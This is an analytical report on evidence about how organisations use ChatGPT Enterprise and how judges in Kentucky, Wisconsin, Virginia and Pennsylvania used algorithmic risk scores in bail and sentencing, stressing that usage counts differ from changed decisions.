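*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses usage logs from January 2024 to March 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that an organisation buys and administers for its staff. Three of the paper's five authors work for OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors for the company. These are vendor figures too, but they don't rely on people's memory.

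Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated for customers grew about sevenfold. Among firms that had signed up by June 2025 it grew about fourfold, so new customers do not explain all of the growth. Use grew faster in early 2026 at both long-standing and recent customers. This points more to a change that reached them all at once, such as a better model, than to each firm slowly learning what the tool is good for. But these figures count tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, so they also rise when a model starts writing longer answers, even if nobody consults it more often.

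Few organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise appear to leave it completely unused. The researchers matched 417 listed American companies to both an account and financial data, and 410 of them had sent messages.

Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but a smaller proportion of their employees used it in any given week. If 30% of employees at one company were active each week, the study's estimate implies about 21% at an otherwise similar company with ten times the staff. The number of messages per active user hardly varied with company size. Weekly use may be lower at large companies because they bought access for only some of their staff, because staff did not receive the access that was bought, or because staff who had access did not use it.

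Counting customers does not show this variation. When Chatterji and colleagues split companies by generated text per employee, heavy users tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee than companies without an account. Light users looked much more like those without an account. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT made any company richer. Richer firms may simply use more of everything, and in a fuller statistical model the link between revenue per employee and use was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

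The analysis of individual workers covered 1,764 organisations, each six months after signing up for ChatGPT, and about 17 million messages. It included only organisations that were still active at that point, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how often organisations stop using the tool.

At the average organisation, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly active users, executives about 10% and early-career workers about 7%. The researchers could not calculate what share of each group was active, because they did not know how many people in each role an organisation employed. Although early-career workers were the smallest of these groups of users, they sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same organisation, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer than average.

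Usage logs may not show whether AI changes decisions, because the people who use it may not be the ones who decide. In the earlier bank example, a junior analyst who prepares loan files may ask ChatGPT dozens of questions, while the head of credit who signs them asks none. Whether AI influenced a loan then depends on what the analyst put in the file and how far the head of credit relied on it. The logs contain the analyst's questions but no information about the head of credit's decision.

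The researchers also used software to sort messages into 60 kinds of task. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical work on digital systems. Users also commonly asked for help drafting messages, looking up facts and getting an overview of a topic. Executives leaned more than others towards overviews, facts, and legal and financial questions, which relate more closely to decisions.

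A message count, like any log, can show that somebody consulted the tool, how often, and roughly for what, but not whether they relied on it. If a loan officer turns down an applicant and then asks ChatGPT to word the letter, the log will show a drafting task. Thousands of such letters would look like heavy use of AI in lending even though no applicant got a different answer. Conversely, a single question about whether a warehouse stands on a flood plain might reverse a decision on a large loan but count as only one message. Chatterji and colleagues note that their task data do not measure the resulting work, productivity or changes in how organisations operate.

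### Use for show

Usage logs become harder to interpret once staff know that managers are reading them. An employee whose appraisal depends on AI use can send one message a week, ignore the reply and carry on as before, and still count as a weekly active user.

Usage figures can mislead when staff consult a tool only to meet a target, as the formula from the first section, *c* × *r*, shows. In that example, loan officers consulted the score in 5% of cases and changed their minds in 20% of those, so the tool changed 1% of decisions. Suppose the bank sets a target and consultation rises to 50%, but officers make the additional consultations only to meet the target and ignore the scores. The tool still changes 1% of decisions, but the log shows ten times as much use, and the share of consultations that change a decision has fallen from 20% to 2%. A manager who sees only the log will report a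 success, while a researcher who sees only the 2% may conclude that the tool gives poor advice, even though the officers who wanted advice are using it exactly as before.

Little evidence exists on how common this is. In 2025 the staffing company Howdy.com surveyed about a thousand American professionals, and one in six said they sometimes pretended to use AI at work. The survey shows that some people will admit to pretending, but it is weak evidence of how many do, because it comes from a company with services to sell and "pretending" could mean anything from nodding along in a meeting to falsifying a report.

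The Danish study offers indirect evidence. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers in the surveyed occupations had used them, against 47% where employers did not. Some of the extra use, or extra reported use, could be compliance. But workers at the encouraging workplaces also reported greater benefits, which suggests that much of the extra use was genuine. Encouragement is also milder than a quota, so little can probably be inferred from these figures about firms that rank their staff by usage.

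OpenAI's records show heavy use by early-career staff, who may have the most tasks that a chatbot can do, or the strongest reasons to be seen using one. A firm could test this by dropping its usage target for a random half of its teams. If those teams then sent far fewer messages while their work stayed the same, most of the lost use had been for show.

### Use that employers do not know about

Staff also use AI that their employer has not approved, recorded or disclosed. This use makes official adoption figures too low, though the same firm's figures can also be inflated by use for show.

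The best official figures come from the ONS. In the early summer of 2026, 55% of British workers said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms with ten or more employees reported using any AI technology. The ONS suggests that employees may be using tools independently of their firms. Even among the largest firms, only 49% reported using AI, so many of the workers who use it are probably employed by firms that don't report using it.

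Much of the gap may come from differences in who is counted. The workers' figure includes the self-employed and people who use AI only for a course they are taking, and it probably includes nurses, teachers and others whom a survey of businesses would miss. The gap also disappears if the workers' figure is taken from a different survey. In research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that the ONS cites, about 36% of British workers said they used AI early in 2026, almost exactly the share of firms.

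Matching totals would not rule out unannounced use, however, because some of the 36% will work at firms that report no AI, while many people at firms that report using AI never use it. Only 15% of businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that more than half their staff used AI in their daily work. Measuring unannounced use properly would require questioning firms and their employees in the same month and comparing the answers firm by firm.

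Purchase records also miss free AI tools that managers know about, because these tools produce no invoice or contract. Among firms using AI in manufacturing, retail, hospitality and administrative services, free software was the most common source reported to the ONS.

In surveys, many employees say they hide their use of AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in their 2024 Work Trend Index that 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Some may not have hidden them, since their employers may not have objected. Microsoft also has an interest in a high number because it sells an approved alternative, an AI assistant built into its office software. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, found that 57% of employees who used AI said they had hidden it and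 presented AI-generated work as their own. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, though the university's researchers led the study. People may also under-report concealment even in an anonymous survey, which would make the true figure higher.

Concealed use affects research on outcomes as well as counts of adopters. Chatterji and colleagues classed a company as a non-adopter if they could not match it to an OpenAI business account. They warn that such a company may use a competitor's product or have staff on personal accounts. If many do, comparing the two groups understates the differences between companies that use AI and those that don't.

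Unofficial AI use can also spoil a field trial. If a bank gives half its loan officers a new AI adviser, but a third of the other half already paste loan files into a chatbot at home, the trial may find no difference between the groups even if both are deciding differently because of AI.

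## Risk scores for bail judges

American courts record whom a judge released, on what terms, and often whether that person later missed a hearing or committed a new crime. ChatGPT's usage logs, by contrast, record what employees asked but not what anyone then decided. A risk score is a number computed from a person's record that estimates the chance of a future event such as rearrest. Several courts began using these scores on a known date, and one withheld them in a random half of its cases. Courts are therefore a better place than most companies to test whether a tool changes decisions.

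Soon after an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the defendant can go home until the case ends. The judge may accept a promise to return to court or set money bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before release. Defendants who cannot raise the money stay in jail without having been convicted. Judges mainly weigh the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, and they decide quickly. In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer describes the case to a judge within 24 hours of booking, usually by telephone, and the judge decides in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

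Supporters of risk scores hoped better predictions would let judges release more people without more crime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm that made the bail decisions itself could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. The courts that adopted scores, however, left the decision to judges.

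### How points become a recommendation

Kentucky's tool was a checklist. Pretrial officers answered yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, and added up points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge heard the level but not the points.

House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who wanted to override the recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough.

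Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn a risk score into a recommendation. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for low and moderate risk cases, those scoring below 14, which were about 90% of all cases. Judges had been granting such release in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, using the same predictions.

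The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures, is also a weighted sum. It uses nine factors, including age and criminal history but not race or sex. It gives each person separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. Local rules then combine these with state law and the county's resources to produce a recommendation, which judges are free to ignore.

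A clerk could calculate either score by hand, but both are still a useful guide to newer AI systems because the judge is in the same position as a loan officer who sees a credit model's output.

### Kentucky: a change that faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what happened after Kentucky's law took effect. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), and the rise was larger among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

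Judges often overrode the state's recommendation against money bail, even while its effect was strong. Albright, using court data up to June 2013, estimates that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. Judges therefore still required money or refused release in roughly half of the cases where the state made that recommendation.

Some of the later decline may have had other causes. Kentucky changed its scoring method in mid-2013, so judges in 2016 were not hearing quite the same assessment as in 2011. A before-and-after comparison also cannot fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in the state's courts.

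Kentucky's pattern is the reverse of an assimilation gap, since judges responded most at the start. An evaluation after a few months would have shown success, but less than half of the gain remained by early 2016.

The effect on decisions may have faded because judges consulted the scores less often, or because they still heard the level in every call but gave it less weight. In the earlier formula, the first would lower *c*, the rate of consultation, and the second would lower *r*, the share of consultations that change a decision. Bail records alone cannot show which fell.

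### Information or protection from blame

Albright asked why the recommendation had worked at all. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

*P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct) > *P*(detention) × *C*(detention).

*P*(misconduct) is the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant, if released without bail, will miss court or be rearrested, and *C*(misconduct) is the harm this would do to the judge's reputation. The right-hand side is the chance that the defendant cannot pay bail and stays in jail, multiplied by the cost of jailing him. A recommendation could change the judge's estimate of the risk. It could also reduce the harm a mistake does to the judge's reputation, since a judge who followed the state's advice can pass on some of the blame.

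Kentucky makes it possible to separate these explanations because pretrial officers already had the risk levels before the June 2011 law. After it took effect, release without money bail jumped for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, the law should have changed little.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.1 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because fewer of them had felony convictions and partly because the label "moderate" sounds better than "high". After the law, the difference was 13.7 percentage points. She attributes the extra 7.6 percentage points to the recommendation, an increase equal to almost half the 16% rate for defendants who scored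 14.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of the recommendation's effect may come from judges hearing that level for the first time. Albright tested this at the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and only the label differs. Crossing that border changed the rate of release without money bail by 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after it. If judges who heard the label reacted to it in the same way in both periods, judges were already considering it in about 81% of cases before the law (6.7 ÷ 8.3). Correcting for this reduces the effect of the recommendation from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

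The 81% is a rough estimate of consultation, since the difference between the two jumps could be due to chance. But few studies of any AI tool have such an estimate, and this one covers a period with no log of what anyone said on the phone.

The most persuasive evidence concerns people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can see without an algorithm that they are low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

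These results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than give judges information, but weaker evidence that it worked by shielding them from blame. The law also made release the default and required judges to give a spoken reason for departing from it, and some judges may have deferred to the legislature. Any of these would raise release rates without adding information. For the blame explanation, Albright relies on anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

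### The same recommendation, unequal overrides

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Under the law, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average.

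Most of this racial difference arose between judges. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. Judges whose caseloads had a Black share 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation by about 4 points less. When Albright let the estimated response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had found the same pattern in release from jail.

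A racial gap can therefore appear statewide even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, and checking individual judges for bias would miss it. Albright suggests that recommendations may give judges less political protection in racially mixed counties, but those counties also differ in other ways, such as how experienced their judges are and how competitive their elections are.

### Dane County's randomised trial

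The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the Public Safety Assessment scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them; otherwise, the judge decided without it. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Judges there choose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail.

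Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the printouts moved judges' decisions modestly towards the recommendations. People with higher scores got cash bail more often, and people with lower scores got it less often.

| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
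| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The printout made no significant difference to new criminal activity after the hearing, which occurred in 27% of cases without it and 28% with it. It also made no significant difference to missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Days in jail may have held steady because most of the additional bail was $500 or less, which many people could perhaps pay quickly.

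Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the scores did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail seems to have deterred hardly anyone. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

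The second explanation alone would be enough. If the printout moved 13 of every 100 people with a score of 5 from a signature bond to cash bail, and cash bail deters 5% of those 13, it would prevent less than one case of misconduct per 100 people. A trial of this size could not reliably detect so small an effect. Even a perfectly accurate score would have done little better, because the choice between a signature bond and cash bail rarely affects what people do.

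### Why the early analysis found so little

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same trial, reported that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions. It used the interim data that the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School had agreed to analyse, which covered the first year of decisions with one year of follow-up. Of 1,891 first arrests, 705 ended in a signature bond when the judge had the printout, and 705 when the judge did not.

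The interim report covered about 40% of the final report's cases, and larger samples make modest effects easier to detect. But the difference comes mostly from measurement. If high scores lead to more bail and low scores to less, the changes can cancel out in the total.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (*PNAS*), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a slightly updated version of the interim data to measure how often judges agreed with the recommendation. Judges agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often when they had the printout, with a standard error of 2 points. This effect was already present in the first year's data, in which the number of signature bonds had not changed. If the printout only moved decisions towards the recommendation, it changed roughly one decision in eighteen.

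The same total may also hide a difference between women and men. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 79% of women got a signature bond without the printout and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. Imai and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive, and with only 400 women in the data, it could easily be due to chance.

Dane County ended randomization before the final results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The summary of the final report, which found no benefit, came out four years later. Any count of courts using risk scores would have included Dane County throughout, but after January 2020 the county had no comparison group to show whether its judges were still using the scores.

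### What the overrides show

Dane County judges made the decision the PSA recommended in about three-quarters of cases when they had the printout and in just under 70% when they did not. The first figure therefore overstates the tool's influence on their decisions.

When judges and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually the harsher. Whether judges were right to override it is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how a person held to cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by comparing the two halves of the trial. In each half,

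needless bail + justified release = share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond.

Needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime if released, and justified release is a signature bond for such a person. Together they cover everyone who would not have committed a new crime. Because chance decided which cases had the printout, that group's share of cases should be the same with and without it, apart from sampling error, so a rise in justified releases implies an equal fall in needless bail. In Imai and colleagues' counts, justified releases were 52.4% of cases without the printout and 53.1% with it, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 points. Mistaken releases, in which someone given a signature bond commits a new crime, can be counted directly, and they fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, and Ben-Michael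 and colleagues conclude that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Their analysis also gives no reason to think judges would have done better by always following the PSA, which would have led to more needless bail. If needless bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime, judges alone did better than the PSA alone. At lower ratios, they could not determine which was better, and the PSA was not clearly ahead at any ratio they tried. They estimate that a judge should see the recommendation only when both scores are fairly high and the violence flag is on, and that even this would cut errors by only about one percentage point.

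Their definition of a correct decision depends only on what the person would do on a signature bond, not on whether bail would have made any difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that it usually would not, which implies that many of the bail decisions counted as correct prevented nothing.

### Virginia: reshuffled sentences

Virginia introduced risk scores at a later stage than bail, when judges sentence people convicted of felonies. In the early 2000s, it added the scores to its sentencing guidelines, which then recommended alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores.

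Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges responded to the recommendation, but followed it for fewer than half of the people recommended for the alternative. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool and disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing.

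For nonviolent offenders as a whole, the chance of incarceration and the average sentence did not change, and the estimates are precise enough to be real evidence of no effect on either. But sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones. If the scores had helped judges identify who was dangerous, reoffending should have fallen even with the same number of people behind bars. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

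The researchers attribute much of this to how judges treat young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores, but judges have long seen youth as a reason for leniency. After the state adopted the scores, young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge may agree with the prediction for a high-scoring nineteen-year-old and still think prison is wrong for someone that age, so a more accurate score would not stop the override.

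The risk scores had limited accuracy. Even one that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. They also checked whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which might have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up, but found that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years.

The sex offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically if the person went on to reoffend. They do not test this directly, but Albright later proposed the same mechanism for bail decisions in Kentucky.

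Racial disparities did not measurably change across Virginia as a whole, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring defendants who were white.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Kentucky is a case of partial policy–practice decoupling that developed over time. Judges changed their decisions at first and then drifted back, but some of the gain remained in 2016. Most Pennsylvania judges, by contrast, ignored their state's sentencing tool outright.

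Dane County is a case of means–ends decoupling because judges there moved towards the recommendations, but crime and missed hearings did not change. Pressing judges to follow the recommendations more closely would probably have led to unnecessary bail without preventing much misconduct.

Virginia began with means–ends decoupling and moved towards policy–practice decoupling as judges used the scores less. Stevenson and Doleac take this decline as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. If they are right, the first kind of decoupling can cause the second, because people stop carrying out a policy that does not seem to work. An official who saw only the falling use might order more training, even though the judges had reason to lose interest. The same might be true of Kentucky, but finding out would require knowing whether the releases that judges stopped granting had been good ones.

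Totals would have misled a court administrator in both Dane County and Virginia. The number of signature bonds in Dane County and the incarceration rate in Virginia stayed level while the tools changed who got which decision. Counting how often judges agree with the recommendation would reveal the change, but it would also have made Virginia's harsher treatment of young defendants look like progress, because each additional young person sent to prison on a high score counts as agreement. Administrators also need to compare decisions with and without the tool by score, age, sex and race.

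## A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Virginia's judges used their risk scores less over time, while most judges in Pennsylvania seem never to have started using theirs. In 2010 the Pennsylvania legislature ordered the state's Commission on Sentencing, which writes the sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment tool. The stated goals were fairer sentences and fewer people in state prisons, according to the public broadcaster WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). The Commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019, and the tool took effect on 1 July 2020.

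### From score to sentence

The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument adds up points for seven factors: age, sex, the number of earlier convictions, the types of earlier conviction, the type of current offence, multiple current convictions, and any juvenile record. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age and one over 49 gets none. Men get one point more than women. The total runs from 0 to 18. The final rules, in the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, class a score below 5 as low risk and 12 or more as high risk. About 18% of offenders fall in the low group, 4% in the high group and the rest in between.

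The score flags people whose risk is unusually low or high, so that the judge will consider ordering a pre-sentence investigation report on the offence and the defendant's background. It does not lead to a recommended sentence. Judges had been ordering these reports in fewer than a third of cases, at rates that varied widely between counties. The Commission hoped that the extra information would help judges spot candidates for alternatives to ordinary prison sentences, such as treatment programmes.

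The tool can therefore change a sentence only if several things happen in a row, which adds terms to the formula from the first section. It flags about 22% of people. Suppose, generously, that judges notice every flag, that in half of those cases they order a report they would not otherwise have ordered, and that they change the sentence after a quarter of those reports. The tool then changes 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.25, or less than 3% of sentences.

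### What the Commission took out

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies on the tool between 2017 and 2019, and that they were overwhelmingly negative. Civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations argued that criminal records reflect biased policing and that the tool would carry the bias into sentences. County probation officers, who write the reports, called the tool "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources". Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to build it.

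They responded by removing the most contested features. The version in the Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (April 2018) differs a good deal from the one that judges received.

| | April 2018 proposal | Tool in force from July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scales | Ten, including one for crimes against a person | One |
| What counts as reoffending | Rearrest, or return to prison for breaking release conditions | Rearrest that leads to a conviction |
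| What the judge sees | A summary of the person's risk | "Additional Information" or "NA" |
| What the judge must consider | The summary | Any additional information that someone provides |

The state bar association suggested hiding the score. Its delegates had voted unanimously to recommend that the Commission reject the tool. The association added that if the purpose was to get more pre-sentence reports written, judges did not need to see the risk assessment. The Commission agreed, but this did not resolve the probation officers' objection, because their departments got no extra money for extra reports.

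The Commission adopted the tool in September 2019 by seven votes to two, as the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019) reported. A week later, eleven state representatives introduced *House Bill No. 1799* (2019) to repeal the mandate, but the mandate was still law in January 2025. Some opponents saw the weakened tool as a victory. The Philadelphia organiser Hannah Sassaman said it would be "considerably less damaging" than the earlier versions.

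### The audit that assumed every judge would comply

Before the vote, the Commission asked a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University to audit the tool's validity, accuracy and fairness. The students received data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 and delivered their report in May 2019. The Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) sets out their four recommendations and the Commission's replies.

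The students found that the general scale performed moderately well and compared favourably with other widely accepted tools. But 48% of the people it classed as high risk did not reoffend, whereas only 16% of those it classed as low risk did. They recommended using only the low-risk category. The Commission replied that the scale had classed 77% of reoffenders as high risk. The 48% and 77% figures can both be right. The first is the chance that a "high risk" label is wrong, which matters most to a judge sentencing someone with that label, while the second is the share of reoffenders that the scale caught.

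Neither figure quite describes the people the tool would have flagged. The Commission's table splits 45,852 people into two nearly equal groups, low and high risk, but the proposed cut-off would have classed only about 16% as high risk. The error rate among those 16% was probably lower.

The Commission kept the high-risk category but accepted the students' advice to raise its threshold from 10 points to 12, although it had warned that this would cut the high-risk group from about 16% of offenders to under 5% and lead to fewer reports. It also followed their advice to drop the scale for crimes against a person. It rejected their advice to remove sex as a factor because its analysis showed that the share of women classed as low risk would fall from 30.5% to 17.3%.

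The audit also projected how often each county would order pre-sentence reports once the tool was in place. It concluded that the rates would become more consistent if reports followed the rate at which the tool flagged people. The projection assumes this would happen and replaces each county's ordering rate with its share of flagged defendants, so it reflects how similar the counties' defendants are without predicting what their judges would do. Pruss criticises the audit for assuming complete uptake and for not consulting the people who would be affected.

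The students answered the questions they were given, and nobody could measure the use of a tool that did not yet exist. But someone could have run a trial in two counties and talked to judges. When Pruss later interviewed judges in the two largest counties, she was hearing the same answers by her third interview. Stevenson's findings on Kentucky's judges had also been public since 2018.

The Commission's workload forecast was based on the same assumption about uptake. The Commission expected the tool to flag about 9,750 cases a year, of which only about 1,000 ended in a state prison sentence. Even if judges had followed every flag, the tool could have kept at most about 1,000 people a year out of state prison.

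### Fifteen judges

Pruss, then at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former Commission staff. These add up to 22, but she gives the total as 23. She wrote to judges, telephoned them and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 86 judges she tried to recruit, 17% took part.

Only two of the 15 regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Others called it "useless", "a non-thing" and "a waste of time". Several asked Pruss to show them where on the sentencing form the notation appears. One had wondered whether it would arrive by email or in "a winter weather alert". Another did not believe that the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two got at least one fact about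 it wrong, such as thinking it showed them a score.

Fifteen volunteers are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if Pruss had picked them at random, finding no changed decisions among them would be compatible with the tool having influenced up to about 18% of the state's judges. But the volunteers probably knew more about the tool than other judges did, which strengthens her conclusion. Judges who know about risk tools are more likely to agree to talk about them, and some of those who declined said they knew too little about this one. The interviewees were also admitting that they disregarded something the state had told them to use, and people seldom invent such admissions. Pruss is open about campaigning against such technology, and she hired two consultants from a group that opposes life sentences without parole to help design her questions. This may have affected her emphasis, but it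 can hardly explain why some judges did not know where the notation was.

### Why they ignored it

Pruss gives three organisational explanations. The first is that judges had settled habits for ordering pre-sentence reports, and these habits differed between counties. Some judges ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never, and none wanted to change. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports contain little that a judge cannot learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer, during which the defendant may be in jail. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

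Her second explanation is that the Commission's concessions left judges with nothing they could use. More than half the judges would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending or how the score is calculated. One asked for the words high, moderate or low, which the Commission had removed to protect defendants. The notation "Additional Information" is also easy to misread. A judge told Pruss that it might raise concern about how dangerous a defendant is, but by the Commission's own percentages about four in five flagged people are low risk.

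The third reason is poor communication. The rules promised six months of training from January 2020, but Commission staff said the pandemic derailed it. The pandemic probably doesn't fully explain the problem, since one judge was attending an online training session in the background while Pruss interviewed them.

Pruss argues that the usual explanations, distrust of algorithms and fear of losing professional autonomy, do not account for the pattern. Four of the 15 judges were knowledgeable advocates of risk assessment, but only one of them regularly consulted this tool. Another liked it but preferred the more detailed assessment already included in the county's reports. The argument is convincing for these enthusiasts, but less so for the judge who told her within ten seconds of starting that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot", or for the roughly half who worried that a formula would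 ignore the defendant's humanity. Pruss reports that such objections mostly came up later in the interviews, when she probed for them, and treats them as secondary. But the order in which people mention reasons is a fairly weak guide to which one moved them, and a judge who has never found the notation has not had to decide whether to trust it.

### No measured effect, and little data since

The Commission reached a similar result from its own records. According to Pruss, its initial analysis, presented in 2021, showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced. The pandemic was disrupting the courts during that period, which could have hidden a small effect, but together with the interviews, the analysis is still good evidence that there was no large effect.

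Most of the obvious indicators would not have shown this. The software calculates the score automatically whenever court staff prepare the sentencing form, so a log of scores would show use in nearly every eligible case. The legislature's mandate was also satisfied. In June 2023 the Commission's director still listed the tool for state senators as one of the ways the Commission promotes effective sentencing (Bergstrom, 2023, *Examining Criminal Justice Statistics and Trends*).

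There is little newer evidence on judges' use of the tool. The Commission's *Reports and Publications* page lists a revalidation, which the rules require every three years. Revalidation checks whether the scores still predict reoffending, which they could do even if no judge read the notation. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) analyses the public testimony from the years before the launch.

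Better data probably exist, because the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* require a judge who sentences a flagged person to record on the form whether the court received and considered additional information. The form goes to the Commission electronically, so the Commission could count, by county and year, how often a flag led to a report. If the flags still prompt almost no reports, this is policy–practice decoupling at the consultation step. Training might then get judges to read the notation, but the judges Pruss interviewed said that the reports rarely influenced their sentences, so compliance would probably mean more work for probation officers and longer waits in jail for low-risk defendants.

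### Judges who cite the score when it helps

Bail judges elsewhere gave a different account to the sociologist Esthappan (2024), who interviewed 27 of them in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023 for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to bail hearings in those courts, a much better response than Pruss got. Esthappan also interviewed lawyers and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

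These judges knew the scores well. Pretrial officers present them at the hearing, which commonly lasts about five minutes, and judges used them selectively to cope with three kinds of pressure. One was the caseload, which led judges who had not read the file to go straight to the score. Another was the law, which requires judges both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions. When weighing these duties, they tended to set the score aside if it conflicted with their own view of the charge. The judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack. In another case that Esthappan watched, she detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

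Politics was the third factor. Judges feared that someone they released would hurt a person and make the news, whereas nobody holds them to account for detaining someone who would have done no harm. They cited the score when it supported their decision, and otherwise began with the word "despite" and gave their own reasons. Esthappan concludes that scores mainly helped judges justify punitive decisions. But one judge admitted in an interview to citing a score to release a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up, which fits Albright's idea that a recommendation can protect a lenient judge from blame.

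Pennsylvania judges did not look at the tool, so it had no influence. Judges in Esthappan's courts did look at the score, but it is unclear whether it changed their decisions or only the reasons they gave for them. Counting mentions of the score in court transcripts would show heavy use whether or not it changed decisions. Esthappan relies on judges' own accounts and says that the study does not systematically measure effects on release.

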